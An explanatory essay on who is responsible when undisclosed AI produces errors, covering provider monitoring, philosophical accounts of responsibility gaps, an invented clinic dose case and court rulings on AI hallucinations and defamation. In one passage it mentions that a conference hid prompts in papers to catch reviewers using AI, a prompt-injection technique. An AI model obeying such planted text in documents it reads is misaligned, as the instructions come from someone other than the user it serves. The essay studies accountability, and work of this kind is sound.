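Tobitt's *AI journalism mistakes* (2026), in the trade publication Press Gazette, lists the main cases in which news organisations have got into trouble over AI. The Mississippi Free Press ran an AI-written column by a fake author and grew suspicious only when the author sent an invoice in a different name. A year earlier, a mismatched invoice had exposed a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard at Wired. The articles themselves did not give either writer away, so a real journalist who submitted the same text with a correct invoice might never have appeared on the list.

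Tobitt asks readers to send in missing cases, and there are probably a great many, given how much undisclosed AI text Russell and colleagues found in American newspapers. A list of main cases cannot show how often hidden AI goes wrong or which errors are most common. Fake authors make better stories than wrong dates, so the list will contain more of them.

### What providers can find out for themselves

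Providers can look for errors without waiting for reports, because they know where their AI is running and many can see what users do with its output. In the invented example, senders who did not know about the AI still corrected 12 of the 50 original errors before sending. A provider that recorded those edits would have 12 clues, compared with less than one from reports.

This is a serious objection to relying on user reports, but edits are an ambiguous signal. In the clinical pilots described earlier, doctors rejected or reworded most of the drafts, often for reasons that need not have involved a factual error. The 12 corrections could be hard to find among hundreds of changes to tone and length. At the catch rates used earlier for crude and convincing errors, 9 of the 12 would also be crude errors, which are easier to catch.

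Some AI intermediaries leave no user edits to study. An iPhone user cannot correct a notification summary, and a person who taps a suggested reply sends it unchanged. For summaries, translations and headlines, the provider could instead compare a sample of outputs with the originals. A reviewer who compared the headline "Steam Machine price revealed" with the Ars Technica article would have immediately seen that it misrepresented the article. This check works even if users don't know about the AI, and it can catch omissions that no reader would notice.

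The VA has tried something closer to this with one tool but not with others. It classed its Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact, a category that requires testing before use and continued monitoring. The scribe also has a feedback loop and a way to detect patterns of error. The chat tools had neither, although staff used them for much the same work. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and left responsibility with the user. The VA Office of Inspector General rejected that comparison because the tools write new content. The scribe shows that monitoring is possible, but the inspectors did not report how many errors its feedback loop had caught, so it is unclear how well the monitoring works.

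Public cases probably make providers look less vigilant than they are. Journalists discovered Google's headlines, and the chief minister's office complained about Meta's translation, but companies have little reason to announce faults they fix before anyone notices. Still, providers don't always find such faults themselves. Xerox had the source code and years to test its machines, yet it learned of the bug from a customer.

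Even then, repairing the copiers was slow. Xerox sold them through a decentralised network and had no central list of customers, so nobody knew how many machines had received the new software. Kriesel suspected that hundreds of thousands were still producing wrong documents. The update could not restore old scans, because a file in which an 8 has replaced a 6 contains no trace of the 6. Anyone who had thrown away the paper original could not check the number.

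## Who is morally responsible for what a hidden AI produced?

Tracing an error to software shows what caused it, but not who deserves blame. The people who built, bought or used the software may each have an excuse. When the AI is hidden, the obvious excuse is ignorance, and whether that excuse is valid depends on what the person could have known and was supposed to find out.

In an invented case, a patient writes to her clinic to ask what dose of a medicine to take. Her prescription is for 5 mg a day. The clinic's AI tool drafts a reply giving the dose as 10 mg and puts it in a nurse's queue, among replies that colleagues have prepared for him to send. Nothing marks it as AI-written, so he assumes that a colleague wrote it after opening the patient's record. He sends it under his own name. The patient believes he wrote it, takes the double dose and becomes ill. The clinic's managers knew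 about the tool and decided not to tell staff. The tool's provider had told the managers that it sometimes got doses wrong.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers traditionally hold people morally responsible only if they had control over what happened and knew the relevant facts. According to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), people must know the particular facts surrounding their action and be able to choose freely among alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that control is required because it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident they could not have avoided by acting differently.

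The nurse had control over the reply. He could have corrected it, deleted it or looked up the prescription, whereas the BBC's editors never saw the Mangione alert before it went out. But he did not know that the dose was wrong or that a machine had written the reply.

His ignorance about the machine matters only if knowing would have changed what he did. If he checks every dose against the prescription, or never checks any, he would have done the same thing anyway. If he checks machine drafts but trusts his colleagues' work, the error got through because the AI was hidden.

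The managers, by contrast, knew about the AI and its errors, but they never saw this reply and could not have stopped it. Hidden AI can therefore split the two conditions between different people, so that nobody clearly meets both.

### When ignorance excuses

Ignorance is a good excuse for someone who had no reason or duty to look further. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, suggests that what people ought to know rises with the stakes and with their role, especially if the role involves deciding on behalf of others. Someone who forwards a machine-translated joke doesn't need to ask who worded it. A nurse who sends out a dose has to meet a higher standard. If checking doses is part of his job, "I didn't know an AI wrote it" is a poor excuse for not checking this one, because people write wrong doses too.

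The nurse may have a better excuse, which is that he relied on the clinic's division of work. Clinics could not function if everyone repeated everyone else's checks. Suppose the person who prepares a reply is supposed to confirm the dose, while the sender checks only that it answers the question and goes to the right patient. The nurse could then reasonably assume that a colleague had opened the patient's record. By hiding the AI, the managers made that assumption false and gave him no way of finding out.

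Ignorance can also be a person's own fault. According to tracing theories, someone can be responsible for a harm they could no longer prevent if it goes back to an earlier "benighting action", one that left them ignorant, that they did control. Himmelreich cites Holly Smith's 1983 paper on culpable ignorance as an example. If the clinic had announced the tool in an email that the nurse deleted unread, his later ignorance would trace back to that deletion. The managers would be culpably ignorant if they had never read the provider's warnings, and more culpable if they had avoided reading them so that they could deny knowing.

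It is hard to say how far back to trace responsibility. Deleting the email was a fault only if the nurse knew, or should have known, that it mattered, and a clinic may send its staff dozens of emails a week. If "should have known" always requires that the person knowingly did wrong at some earlier point, most careless people are blameless. The alternative is to ask what a conscientious person in the same job would have found out. That seems the better test for professional work, because anyone who becomes a nurse accepts some duty to stay informed. It also protects him if the email's subject line was "System update 4.2", since a conscientious nurse might have deleted it too.

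### Why nobody steps forward

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability in computing. She held that people are blameworthy when their faulty action causes harm, and accountable when they step forward to answer for it. She worried that computers would let blameworthy people avoid answering for the harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits the four barriers for machine learning.

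One barrier is that "many hands" contribute to the output. In the clinic's case, one company may have trained the language model, another built the drafting tool on top of it, and a third connected it to the patient records. The managers then switched it on, and the nurse pressed "send". Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because it is statistical and some error is inherent. If a program for detecting skin cancer has an expected accuracy of 94%, its developers can call any particular misdiagnosis expected, and the provider could say the same about the wrong dose.

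Nissenbaum also described "ownership without liability", where software companies use their terms of service to deny responsibility for products they own. Her remaining barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat, which she compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since both help cause the harm but neither intends it.

Nobody can use an AI as a scapegoat while it stays hidden. Until the tool comes to light, the patient will blame the nurse, and the nurse will blame his colleague, so the managers may avoid blame. Once it comes to light, the managers can try to avoid blame again by saying that the software made a mistake.

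Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call a related practice "agency laundering". An organisation launders its agency when it uses a system to distance itself from its own choices, as when an employer lets an algorithm pick whom to dismiss and presents the list as the computer's decision. This works best when everyone can see the system, because the employer has to be able to point to it. The clinic's managers could point to the tool only after somebody discovered it, and until then they would be letting the nurse take the blame.

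Neither account excuses the clinic. Nissenbaum's barriers explain why nobody comes forward, but people can still be at fault. The managers were at fault for concealing a tool that they knew made dosage errors, and on the laundering account they are the main culprits. The provider was at fault if it tested the tool carelessly or knew that clinics were hiding it from staff. The nurse was at fault only if he skipped a check he was responsible for making. Cooper and colleagues add that tracing harm through components built by others is a technical problem that people can address, so the number of people involved does not excuse anyone who has not tried to trace the harm.

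### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias thinks that in some cases nobody is responsible. His argument begins with ordinary machines. The manufacturer describes in the operating manual what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual takes over control of the machine, and with it responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible.

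Machines that learn make it harder to hold an operator or manufacturer responsible. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to a building's traffic and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The operator didn't command this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Nobody had enough control to be responsible, and Matthias concludes that blaming someone anyway would be unjust. He calls this the responsibility gap.

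On this account, the nurse is not responsible for the AI's error. He never saw a manual, so control of the tool never passed to him, much as control of the 737 MAX never fully passed to its first crews. The managers received the provider's documents but could not learn from them which replies would be wrong, and the provider did not know either. So it seems that nobody is responsible for this dose.

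Two of Matthias's remarks narrow the responsibility gap. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers. He also considers having an expert verify the machine's output, but rules this out for his example, a program that detects lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. The clinic did have a qualified person already reading the replies, but the managers wasted that check by not telling him what he was reading. Most of the gap in this case comes from their decision, not from anything unavoidable about machine learning. Matthias's argument is also strongest for machines that keep learning in use. A drafting tool that changes only when the provider updates it is easier to test.

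*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, the gap in culpability. It also points out that bureaucracies and companies produced such gaps long before machines could learn. The right-hand column applies the paper's distinctions to the clinic.

| Form of responsibility | What it involves | Possible gap at the clinic |
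|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong, given one's intentions, knowledge or control | Everyone can say they could not have foreseen or stopped this wrong dose |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | The nurse cannot tell the patient why the reply said 10 mg |
| Public accountability | Public bodies explaining their conduct to a forum that can question them | If the clinic is public, its overseers cannot ask about a tool they have not heard of |
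| Active responsibility | Recognising and carrying out one's duty to prevent harm | The managers see the tool as a way to save time and leave safety to the provider |

Hiding the AI probably does the most damage to moral accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient because the AI behind it is opaque. That doctor can at least say that the diagnosis came from a machine. The nurse, unaware of the AI, would sincerely but falsely explain that a colleague had looked at the record. Making the AI easier to interpret would not help him, because he would have no reason to consult it.

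Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject what they call Matthias's "fatalism", the view that the gap is new and intractable, and "deflationism", the view that it is neither new nor a problem. Some deflationists compare AI to a bridge that collapses although everybody took reasonable care. They argue that nobody is culpable in such a case, and that society accepts this as long as the risks are low and fairly shared. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI. That is true in general, but the clinic's case looks easier than most. Its managers resemble engineers who knew of a weakness in the bridge and did not tell the inspectors. On the four-gap view, the managers failed in their active responsibility before anyone was harmed, and so did the provider if it left its customers to notice the problem of unsuspecting staff. The nurse's active duties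 depend on what he could have known.

### Critics of the gap

In Himmelreich's main example, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He defines a person as controlling an outcome if they could give some order and, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would happen if they gave it and would not happen if they didn't.

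The commander did not control whether these soldiers died, because in a similar situation the weapon might have attacked someone else or nobody. But they did control whether there was any risk of such a bombing, because no target could be hit unless they gave the order. Himmelreich argues that control over the risk is enough to meet the control condition, so the commander has to answer for taking it. He also thinks the knowledge condition is easy to meet, since anybody can foresee that mistakes will sometimes happen.

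The clinic's managers controlled a risk in the same way, and the provider had told them about it. Himmelreich writes only about commanders, but his reasoning also seems to cover the provider, which decided to sell the tool. The nurse had more control than any of them by Himmelreich's definition, because this wrong dose would reach the patient only if he sent it. But control is only one of the conditions for moral responsibility, and the nurse did not know what he was sending.

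The comparison with the commander is imperfect because no bombs would fall without the order, whereas the clinic's staff would still get some doses wrong if they wrote the replies themselves. If the tool makes fewer mistakes than they do, adopting it may have been the right decision. Himmelreich's account allows for this because he separates being answerable from being blameworthy. In another of his examples, a mountain rescue commander orders a risky rescue, and the climber and a ranger die. The commander must explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but may not deserve blame. The managers could likewise be answerable for adopting the tool without deserving blame. Concealing it from the nurse was a separate decision that seems much harder to justify.

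Daniel Tigard denies that there is any gap to fill, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument. If responsibility for what a machine did can be traced to humans, there is no gap. If it can't, and machines are not fit to blame, then there is nobody whom it would be right to hold responsible, and the demand for a culprit is itself a mistake. (Danaher's own view is that some gaps are welcome because they spare people from tragic choices, but there was nothing tragic about the choice between 5 and 10 mg.)

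Tracing works well enough in the clinic's case, since the managers and the provider both made choices that led to the wrong dose. Tigard's answer is less satisfying where tracing fails, because someone who was harmed may reasonably want an explanation even if nobody deserves blame. But Tigard thinks responsibility is about more than blame. *Find the Gap* (2024) quotes him as saying that often "we want to see that the future is better than the past". On this view, the managers and the provider owe the patient an answer and a safer system, and the nurse should help establish what went wrong.

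*Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* discusses demanding answers as a way to locate responsibility. This can work even if people start with the wrong person. The patient asks the nurse why he doubled her dose. The nurse asks the colleague who he thinks wrote the reply, the colleague denies it, and somebody looks into the software. But the questions may stop early, for example if the patient quietly changes clinics or the managers discipline the nurse before anyone talks to the colleague.

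Kiener (2025) goes further than Tigard and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. The managers and the provider would both be responsible, and perhaps the nurse too. This describes the case better than a responsibility gap does. Shared responsibility also brings back the problem of many hands, because each person can wait for someone else to own up.

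### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human takes the blame, which protects the technology. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The pilots were easy to blame, but Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at a very difficult moment.

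Unlike the pilots, who knew they had an autopilot and supervised it as part of their job, the nurse did not know he was supervising anything. His case is still similar in its effects, because he was the nearest human, he could do little about how the tool worked, and blaming him protects the tool. His position may even be worse, because he can't tell investigators what the tool did or ask for better training before something goes wrong, as a pilot can.

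The term fits his colleague less well. If the nurse says his colleague wrote the reply and the managers believe him, she takes the blame for a system she never touched. Elish was describing people with limited control, and the colleague had none, so "scapegoat" seems the better word. The same goes for a news outlet blamed for a summary it never saw.

An essay on AIhub argues that Elish's idea is incomplete because the human in the crumple zone also does the routine work of correcting the system, and the system then gets the credit for being reliable. Hiding the AI makes this worse. If the nurse had corrected the dose, he would have thought he was fixing a colleague's mistake, and the managers might have counted the reply as one of the tool's successes.

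People who knowingly write with AI face a similar imbalance. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) discusses an influential argument that they can be blamed when the text is wrong but do not earn matching praise when it is good. They also have a motive to keep quiet about the AI, since admitting to it may reduce the praise they receive.

Elish's idea is mainly about who gets blamed, so it does not settle how much blame the nurse deserves. But it is a reason to be suspicious of any investigation that looks no further than him.

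### Does whoever hides the AI take on the responsibility?

Most of these accounts suggest that the managers are responsible. The nurse has an excuse to the extent that he did not know about the AI and could not have been expected to. The managers created that excuse by hiding the AI, even though they could foresee that he would check a colleague's reply less carefully than a machine's. Someone who takes the warning label off a bottle of acid is responsible when the next person handles it carelessly. Similarly, the managers are responsible for the errors that the nurse would have caught if they had told him.

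He might have missed the errors even if he had known about the AI. The doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues knew about it and still missed most of the planted errors. In the earlier invented example, senders missed 38 errors instead of 26 when the AI was hidden from them, and nobody could say which 12 were the extra ones. This limits what the argument can prove, but it does not clear the managers. Himmelreich's reasoning implies that they are still answerable for the 26 errors that senders would have missed anyway, because they chose to run the tool. They are also responsible for denying every patient a better chance of a correct reply.

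Often nobody decides to hide the AI. A provider ships a tool without a notice, the clinic accepts the default settings, and neither thinks about what the nurse will assume. There is then no concealer to take on the nurse's responsibility. But if it was somebody's job to introduce the tool to staff, that person carelessly neglected a duty to inform, which is still a fault, though usually a less blameworthy one than deceit.

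The managers can be responsible without the nurse being any less so. If he was supposed to check every dose and didn't, he is responsible for that whatever they did. Their concealment adds to the total responsibility, and it reduces his responsibility only where it gave him a real excuse. Some undisclosed tools make no moral difference. A patient has no complaint if the nurse used a spelling checker without saying so, because knowing about it would not have given her a reason to act differently.

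The most serious difficulty is that the argument seems to imply that disclosure removes responsibility. If hiding the AI makes managers responsible, they may conclude that revealing it clears them. They could add "AI-generated draft, please verify" to every reply, give the nurse 20 seconds to check each one, and blame him for whatever he missed. The notice would then help make him a moral crumple zone. The argument is sound only as a claim that concealment adds responsibility. It doesn't support the idea that disclosure alone fulfils an organisation's duty.

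### Unowned judgment

In the workshop position paper *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) argues that asking whether someone used or disclosed AI misses a deeper problem. Ye calls a judgment "unowned" if AI has shaped it and no person or institution is prepared to stand behind it. The clinic's reply is an example. The nurse thought his colleague stood behind the dose, the patient thought the nurse did, and nobody had decided that 10 mg was right.

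Ye's main example is peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers. One reviewer might form an opinion alone and use AI to polish the wording. Another might submit objections that a model produced and be unable to defend them. Only the second has failed as a reviewer. In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who had broken a ban on AI, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye points out that such detection reveals little about which judgments a reviewer handed over to AI. The same is true of a record showing that AI wrote a sentence, because somebody may have checked the sentence and adopted it as their own.

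In a second example, journalists in Chinese newsrooms widely used AI for drafting, summarising and translation but were often reluctant to tell colleagues in case they seemed lazy. Such a journalist may take full ownership of an article and still hide the use of AI. So ownership and disclosure can each occur without the other.

Ye proposes "ownership checkpoints", points at which a named person must be able to explain a judgment, endorse it, and take responsibility for correcting it. At the clinic, someone would have to confirm each dose against the prescription before the reply went out, which would also settle who answers to the patient. That check could have caught the error even if the nurse had never learned about the AI, because he would no longer have relied on a colleague who didn't exist.

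Ye supports this with argument and two illustrative cases, but does not test whether checkpoints reduce errors. Research on complacency gives some reason to doubt that they do, because people can easily start clicking through confirmations that are nearly always correct. A checkpoint also puts one person's name on each judgment, and if that person has no time to check and no power to refuse, it only makes them easier to blame. For the nurse to be responsible for the dose, the clinic would have to give him access to the record, time to read it, and the authority to hold back a reply he is unsure about.

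## Whom do courts hold liable?

Legal liability does not always follow moral blame. A court can penalise someone who did not know an AI was involved if that person had a duty to check its output, and it can leave the victim to bear part of a loss. Judges have rarely excused lawyers for failing to recognise AI text in their own filings. A German court has held Google liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, while similar American cases remain undecided. These cases reached court because somebody discovered the AI, and people who never discover it have much less legal help.

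### Lawyers who did not know

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the claimant. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to lawyers at K&L Gates. They worked it into the brief without knowing that AI had produced it, and without asking. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. According to the sanctions order, C.D. Cal. (2025), about nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

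The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as special master to settle the parties' disputes over evidence. He found the brief's authorities persuasive at first, but when he looked them up, he could not find two of the cases. He asked about them, and K&L Gates sent a new version without those two but with about half a dozen other AI errors. He did not learn about the AI until after he had ordered the lawyers to explain themselves.

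Wilner faulted both firms. He called the undisclosed use of AI for a first draft "flat-out wrong" and wrote that passing the draft on without disclosing this had put the K&L Gates lawyers "in harm's way". But he also found those lawyers' conduct "deeply troubling", because they had not checked the research and then failed to correct it when they had the chance. He concluded that the lawyers' combined behaviour was "tantamount to bad faith".

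Wilner threw out the brief, refused the claimant the evidence she sought, and ordered the firms to pay State Farm $31,100. Most of this covered his own fees, and $5,000 went towards State Farm's legal costs. He did not divide the sum between the firm that had hidden the AI and the firm that had not known about it, so State Farm could collect all of it from either. He penalised no individual lawyer, because they had admitted their mistakes and apologised. He wrote that the claimant was "clearly not at fault" and did not make her pay anything, but she still lost the dispute over the evidence.

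In 2023, Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, was asking a New York court to end his supervised release early. He gave his own lawyer three cases he had found with Google Bard, the chatbot that later became Gemini, but none of them existed. Cohen told the court that he had taken Bard for "a super-charged search engine" and had not realised that it could make cases up. His lawyer thought the cases came from another lawyer who was helping Cohen, and did not check them. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), the judge criticised the lawyer's carelessness but imposed no sanctions, because he found that neither man had acted in bad faith.

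The two cases differ mainly in what happened after the error. Wilner noted that a colleague of Cohen's lawyer volunteered that she could not verify the citations, and that the lawyer said he would have withdrawn them at once. K&L Gates received a direct warning and still filed more invented material.

Other lawyers have said that an everyday tool misled them. In *Ayinde*, which the High Court in London considered in June 2025, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases. She denied using AI tools but said she might have relied on AI summaries in her search results without realising what they were. The judges rejected her account of where the cases came from and referred her to her regulator. In *Al-Haroun*, heard at the same time, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist, and the judges referred the solicitor to his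 regulator too.

Three months later, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. He had drafted his briefs himself, asked ChatGPT to improve the writing, and filed the results without reading them through. Twenty-one of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He said he had not known that such tools invent legal sources.

Ignorance is a weak defense for these lawyers because their duty does not depend on who or what supplied a citation. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies that its legal arguments are sound, following "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A reasonable inquiry includes looking up the cases, even if a trusted colleague found them. Ignorance can still affect the penalty because it helps show that the lawyer did not act in bad faith, especially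 if the lawyer admits the error quickly.

These cases are a poor guide to how courts would treat other people who pass on AI text. Lawyers have an explicit duty to check, and they can look up a case quickly. A manager who forwards inaccurate AI-written meeting minutes has not signed anything certifying their accuracy and may have no other record to compare them with.

### Google's own words

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making a series of claims about a local publisher and one of its companies (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned two AI Overviews from that January. They appeared when someone typed the publisher's name followed by the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested.

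One overview began with "Yes" and said that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The overviews described subscription traps, frequent name changes and links to other companies, and one advised customers not to pay unjustified bills. The first source they cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher. The AI seems to have mixed up several companies.

The publisher's lawyers emailed a complaint on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days after the first complaint, a similar overview still appeared. Google later asked for more information, and the overview eventually changed to warn readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

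Google argued that it was only running a search engine. Germany's highest civil court had ruled in 2018 that search engines need not check the pages they list and must act only when someone alerts them to an obvious violation of the law. The Munich judges held that this protection did not cover the overviews because they were Google's own content.

The judges noted that the AI had summarised the search results in its own words, arranged them under its own headings and added advice. More importantly, the overview contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The judges held Google responsible because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. They reasoned that Google could also have checked the overview against the linked pages without contacting their authors, and that people can do without AI summaries, although they need search engines to use the internet sensibly.

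Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a false statement is not lawful just because readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper front pages, since many people read only the headline. The judges added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

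Their most important argument in relation to hidden AI is that people it harms could otherwise have nobody to hold liable. The publisher could not have sued the linked websites, because none of them had made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false statement that took some investigation to disprove. By the same reasoning, a news outlet would not be liable for a headline that Google's AI had rewritten, because the outlet did not make the statement.

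One part of the ruling would be harder to apply to a hidden AI. German courts treat a company as having adopted other people's content if a reasonable user would think it had taken responsibility for it. The AI Overviews had a heading that identified them as AI and appeared as Google's answer, but an unmarked AI headline on a news story looks like the outlet's own. A claimant would then have to rely on the judges' other point, that Google's system created the statement.

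The ruling is only an interim injunction. It forbids Google to repeat the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but awards no damages. German law allows such an order without proof that the defendant was at fault, but generally requires that proof for damages. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, called the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Google announced that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). No appeal decision appears to have followed by early December 2026.

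### American suits over AI answers

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed late in 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Some told the company that, according to Google, Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* describes the suit Wolf River filed in March 2025. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million.

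No court has yet decided whether Google is liable to Wolf River. The parties spent much of 2025 arguing over which court should hear the case. Google had moved it from state to federal court, where companies often prefer to defend themselves, but in January 2026 a federal judge found that Google had acted too late and sent the case back to state court (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Legal news services don't seem to have reported any later step.

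James Keene's suit against Google in Illinois has gone further. Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that Google falsely said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene v. Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. He alleges that he complained to Google in May 2025 and received a private apology, but that an AI Overview still included the life-sentence claim in June 2026. Google had not answered the amended complaint at the time of Bot Mutiny's report.

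Keene's complaints to Google matter because the court treats him as a limited public figure, so he has to prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. A complaint about an error is good evidence that the company knew of it. The Munich judges also considered whether Google's duty to check might begin only when somebody complains, but they did not have to decide because the publisher had complained. The provider of a hidden AI may never receive such a complaint, which makes the provider harder to sue.

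Google argued in Keene's case that AI Overviews are not statements of fact, partly because of a notice that AI "may include mistakes". The judge found that the parties disagreed about whether the notice had appeared. A similar argument helped OpenAI in an earlier case, described in Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The radio host Mark Walters sued the company in 2023 over a false answer from ChatGPT. In May 2025 the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT warned users about errors and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. The provider of a hidden AI could not use this defence, because its readers have had no warning.

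American providers also get less protection than websites do from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents people from suing a site over content that somebody else supplied. In a discussion published by the Hoover Institution, the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue that the law does not protect content that a company's own AI generates. Their view resembles the Munich judges' reasoning, but American appeal courts have not yet settled the question.

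Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over what he says were false accusations by its chatbot Bard that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused Google's request to dismiss the suit. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes her as calling the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law", but she relied on ordinary defamation precedents and decided only that the suit could continue. Bard was openly labelled as a chatbot, so the case is of little use in predicting who would be liable for AI that readers do not recognise.

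### Dividing $100,000

A company that deploys an AI cannot avoid liability by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Often several parties contribute to one harm, so the company that supplied the software may also be at fault, and sometimes the person harmed is too.

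Suppose the patient from the invented clinic case sues in an American court over $100,000 in losses. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the AI's provider, 30% to the clinic (including its nurse), and 10% to the patient because her pill bottle showed the right dose.

Under comparative negligence, the court reduces her compensation by her share of the fault, so she can recover $90,000. A few states keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which she recovers nothing if she is at all at fault. Many states have adopted a compromise in which she recovers nothing only if her share reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%.

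Another set of rules determines who pays the $90,000. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole sum from either defendant, and that defendant can then usually try to recover the other's share. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with most of the fault. The choice of rule matters to the patient only if a defendant can't pay. If the provider is bankrupt, for example, several liability could leave her without the provider's share.

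| Rule | Patient receives if both can pay | Patient receives if the provider cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Joint and several liability only at 51% fault or more | $90,000 | $30,000 |

Suppose nobody discovers the AI, so the jury considers only the clinic and the patient. If it keeps their shares in the same proportion, 30 to 10, the clinic gets 75% of the fault and the patient 25%. The clinic pays $75,000 instead of $30,000, and the patient recovers $15,000 less than she would have from two solvent defendants.

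The effect can be worse in a state that bars claimants who are 50% at fault. Suppose the jury would have assigned 40% of the fault to the provider and 30% each to the clinic and the patient. The patient could then have recovered $70,000. Without the provider, the clinic and the patient are each 50% at fault, so she recovers nothing, even though her conduct was the same.

Several liability therefore gives the clinic a financial reason to reveal the AI, since naming the provider reduces what the clinic owes from $75,000 to $30,000. But revealing the tool would also reveal that the managers had hidden it, which might lead the jury to raise the clinic's share.

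In Nguyen and colleagues' study, mock jurors sometimes moved an AI's share of the fault to the victim. To help victims, the researchers suggest a narrow exception that would apply joint and several liability to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect the patient if the provider went bankrupt, but a party with little fault could end up paying nearly everything. In one of the paper's examples, a rich defendant with 1% of the fault has to pay $99,000 because the victim chooses to collect from it alone. If the exception covers users, that defendant could be someone who carelessly pasted one AI paragraph into a letter.

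Colorado has taken a different approach to discrimination claims. Nguyen and colleagues report that the state's 2026 law, which replaced its earlier AI Act, divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It covers claims under the state's antidiscrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. For example, if a biased hiring tool led an employer to reject an applicant, a court would weigh the developer's fault, such as poor testing, against the employer's, such as ignoring signs of bias.

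The rule makes it harder for either company to place all the fault on the other. It helps only if the applicant knows or suspects that software influenced the decision. It also does not cover most errors in this field, such as a wrong dose or a false headline, because they do not involve discrimination. Developers and deployers can often agree by contract which of them will pay, but the people harmed have no part in that negotiation.

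### Suing a company you have never heard of

A claimant normally has to name a defendant and state facts that support the claim. Wolf River could name Google because its customers told it where they had read the false statement, and the Munich publisher had copies of labelled overviews. A patient who didn't know that AI had drafted a letter signed by a nurse would sue the nurse or the clinic, and would have no reason to ask a software company for its records.

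Suing the clinic may still reveal the AI's involvement. Once an American civil case begins, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena them from outsiders. The patient's lawyer could ask whether any software drafted or altered the letter, then demand the draft, the model version and the logs. As undisclosed AI becomes more common, lawyers would be sensible to ask this routinely. But they have to ask before the case ends and before the clinic or provider deletes the records.

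Starbuck's claim against Google shows how much depends on the standard a court applies before the parties exchange evidence. He alleged that Google had deliberately built bias against him into its AI, and said he had learned this from the chatbot itself. In the opinion, published by Delaware Courts, the judge called the theory "sensational" but applied a "plaintiff-friendly standard" and would not reject it at that stage. A court with stricter rules might dismiss a claim from someone who only suspected that AI had been involved.

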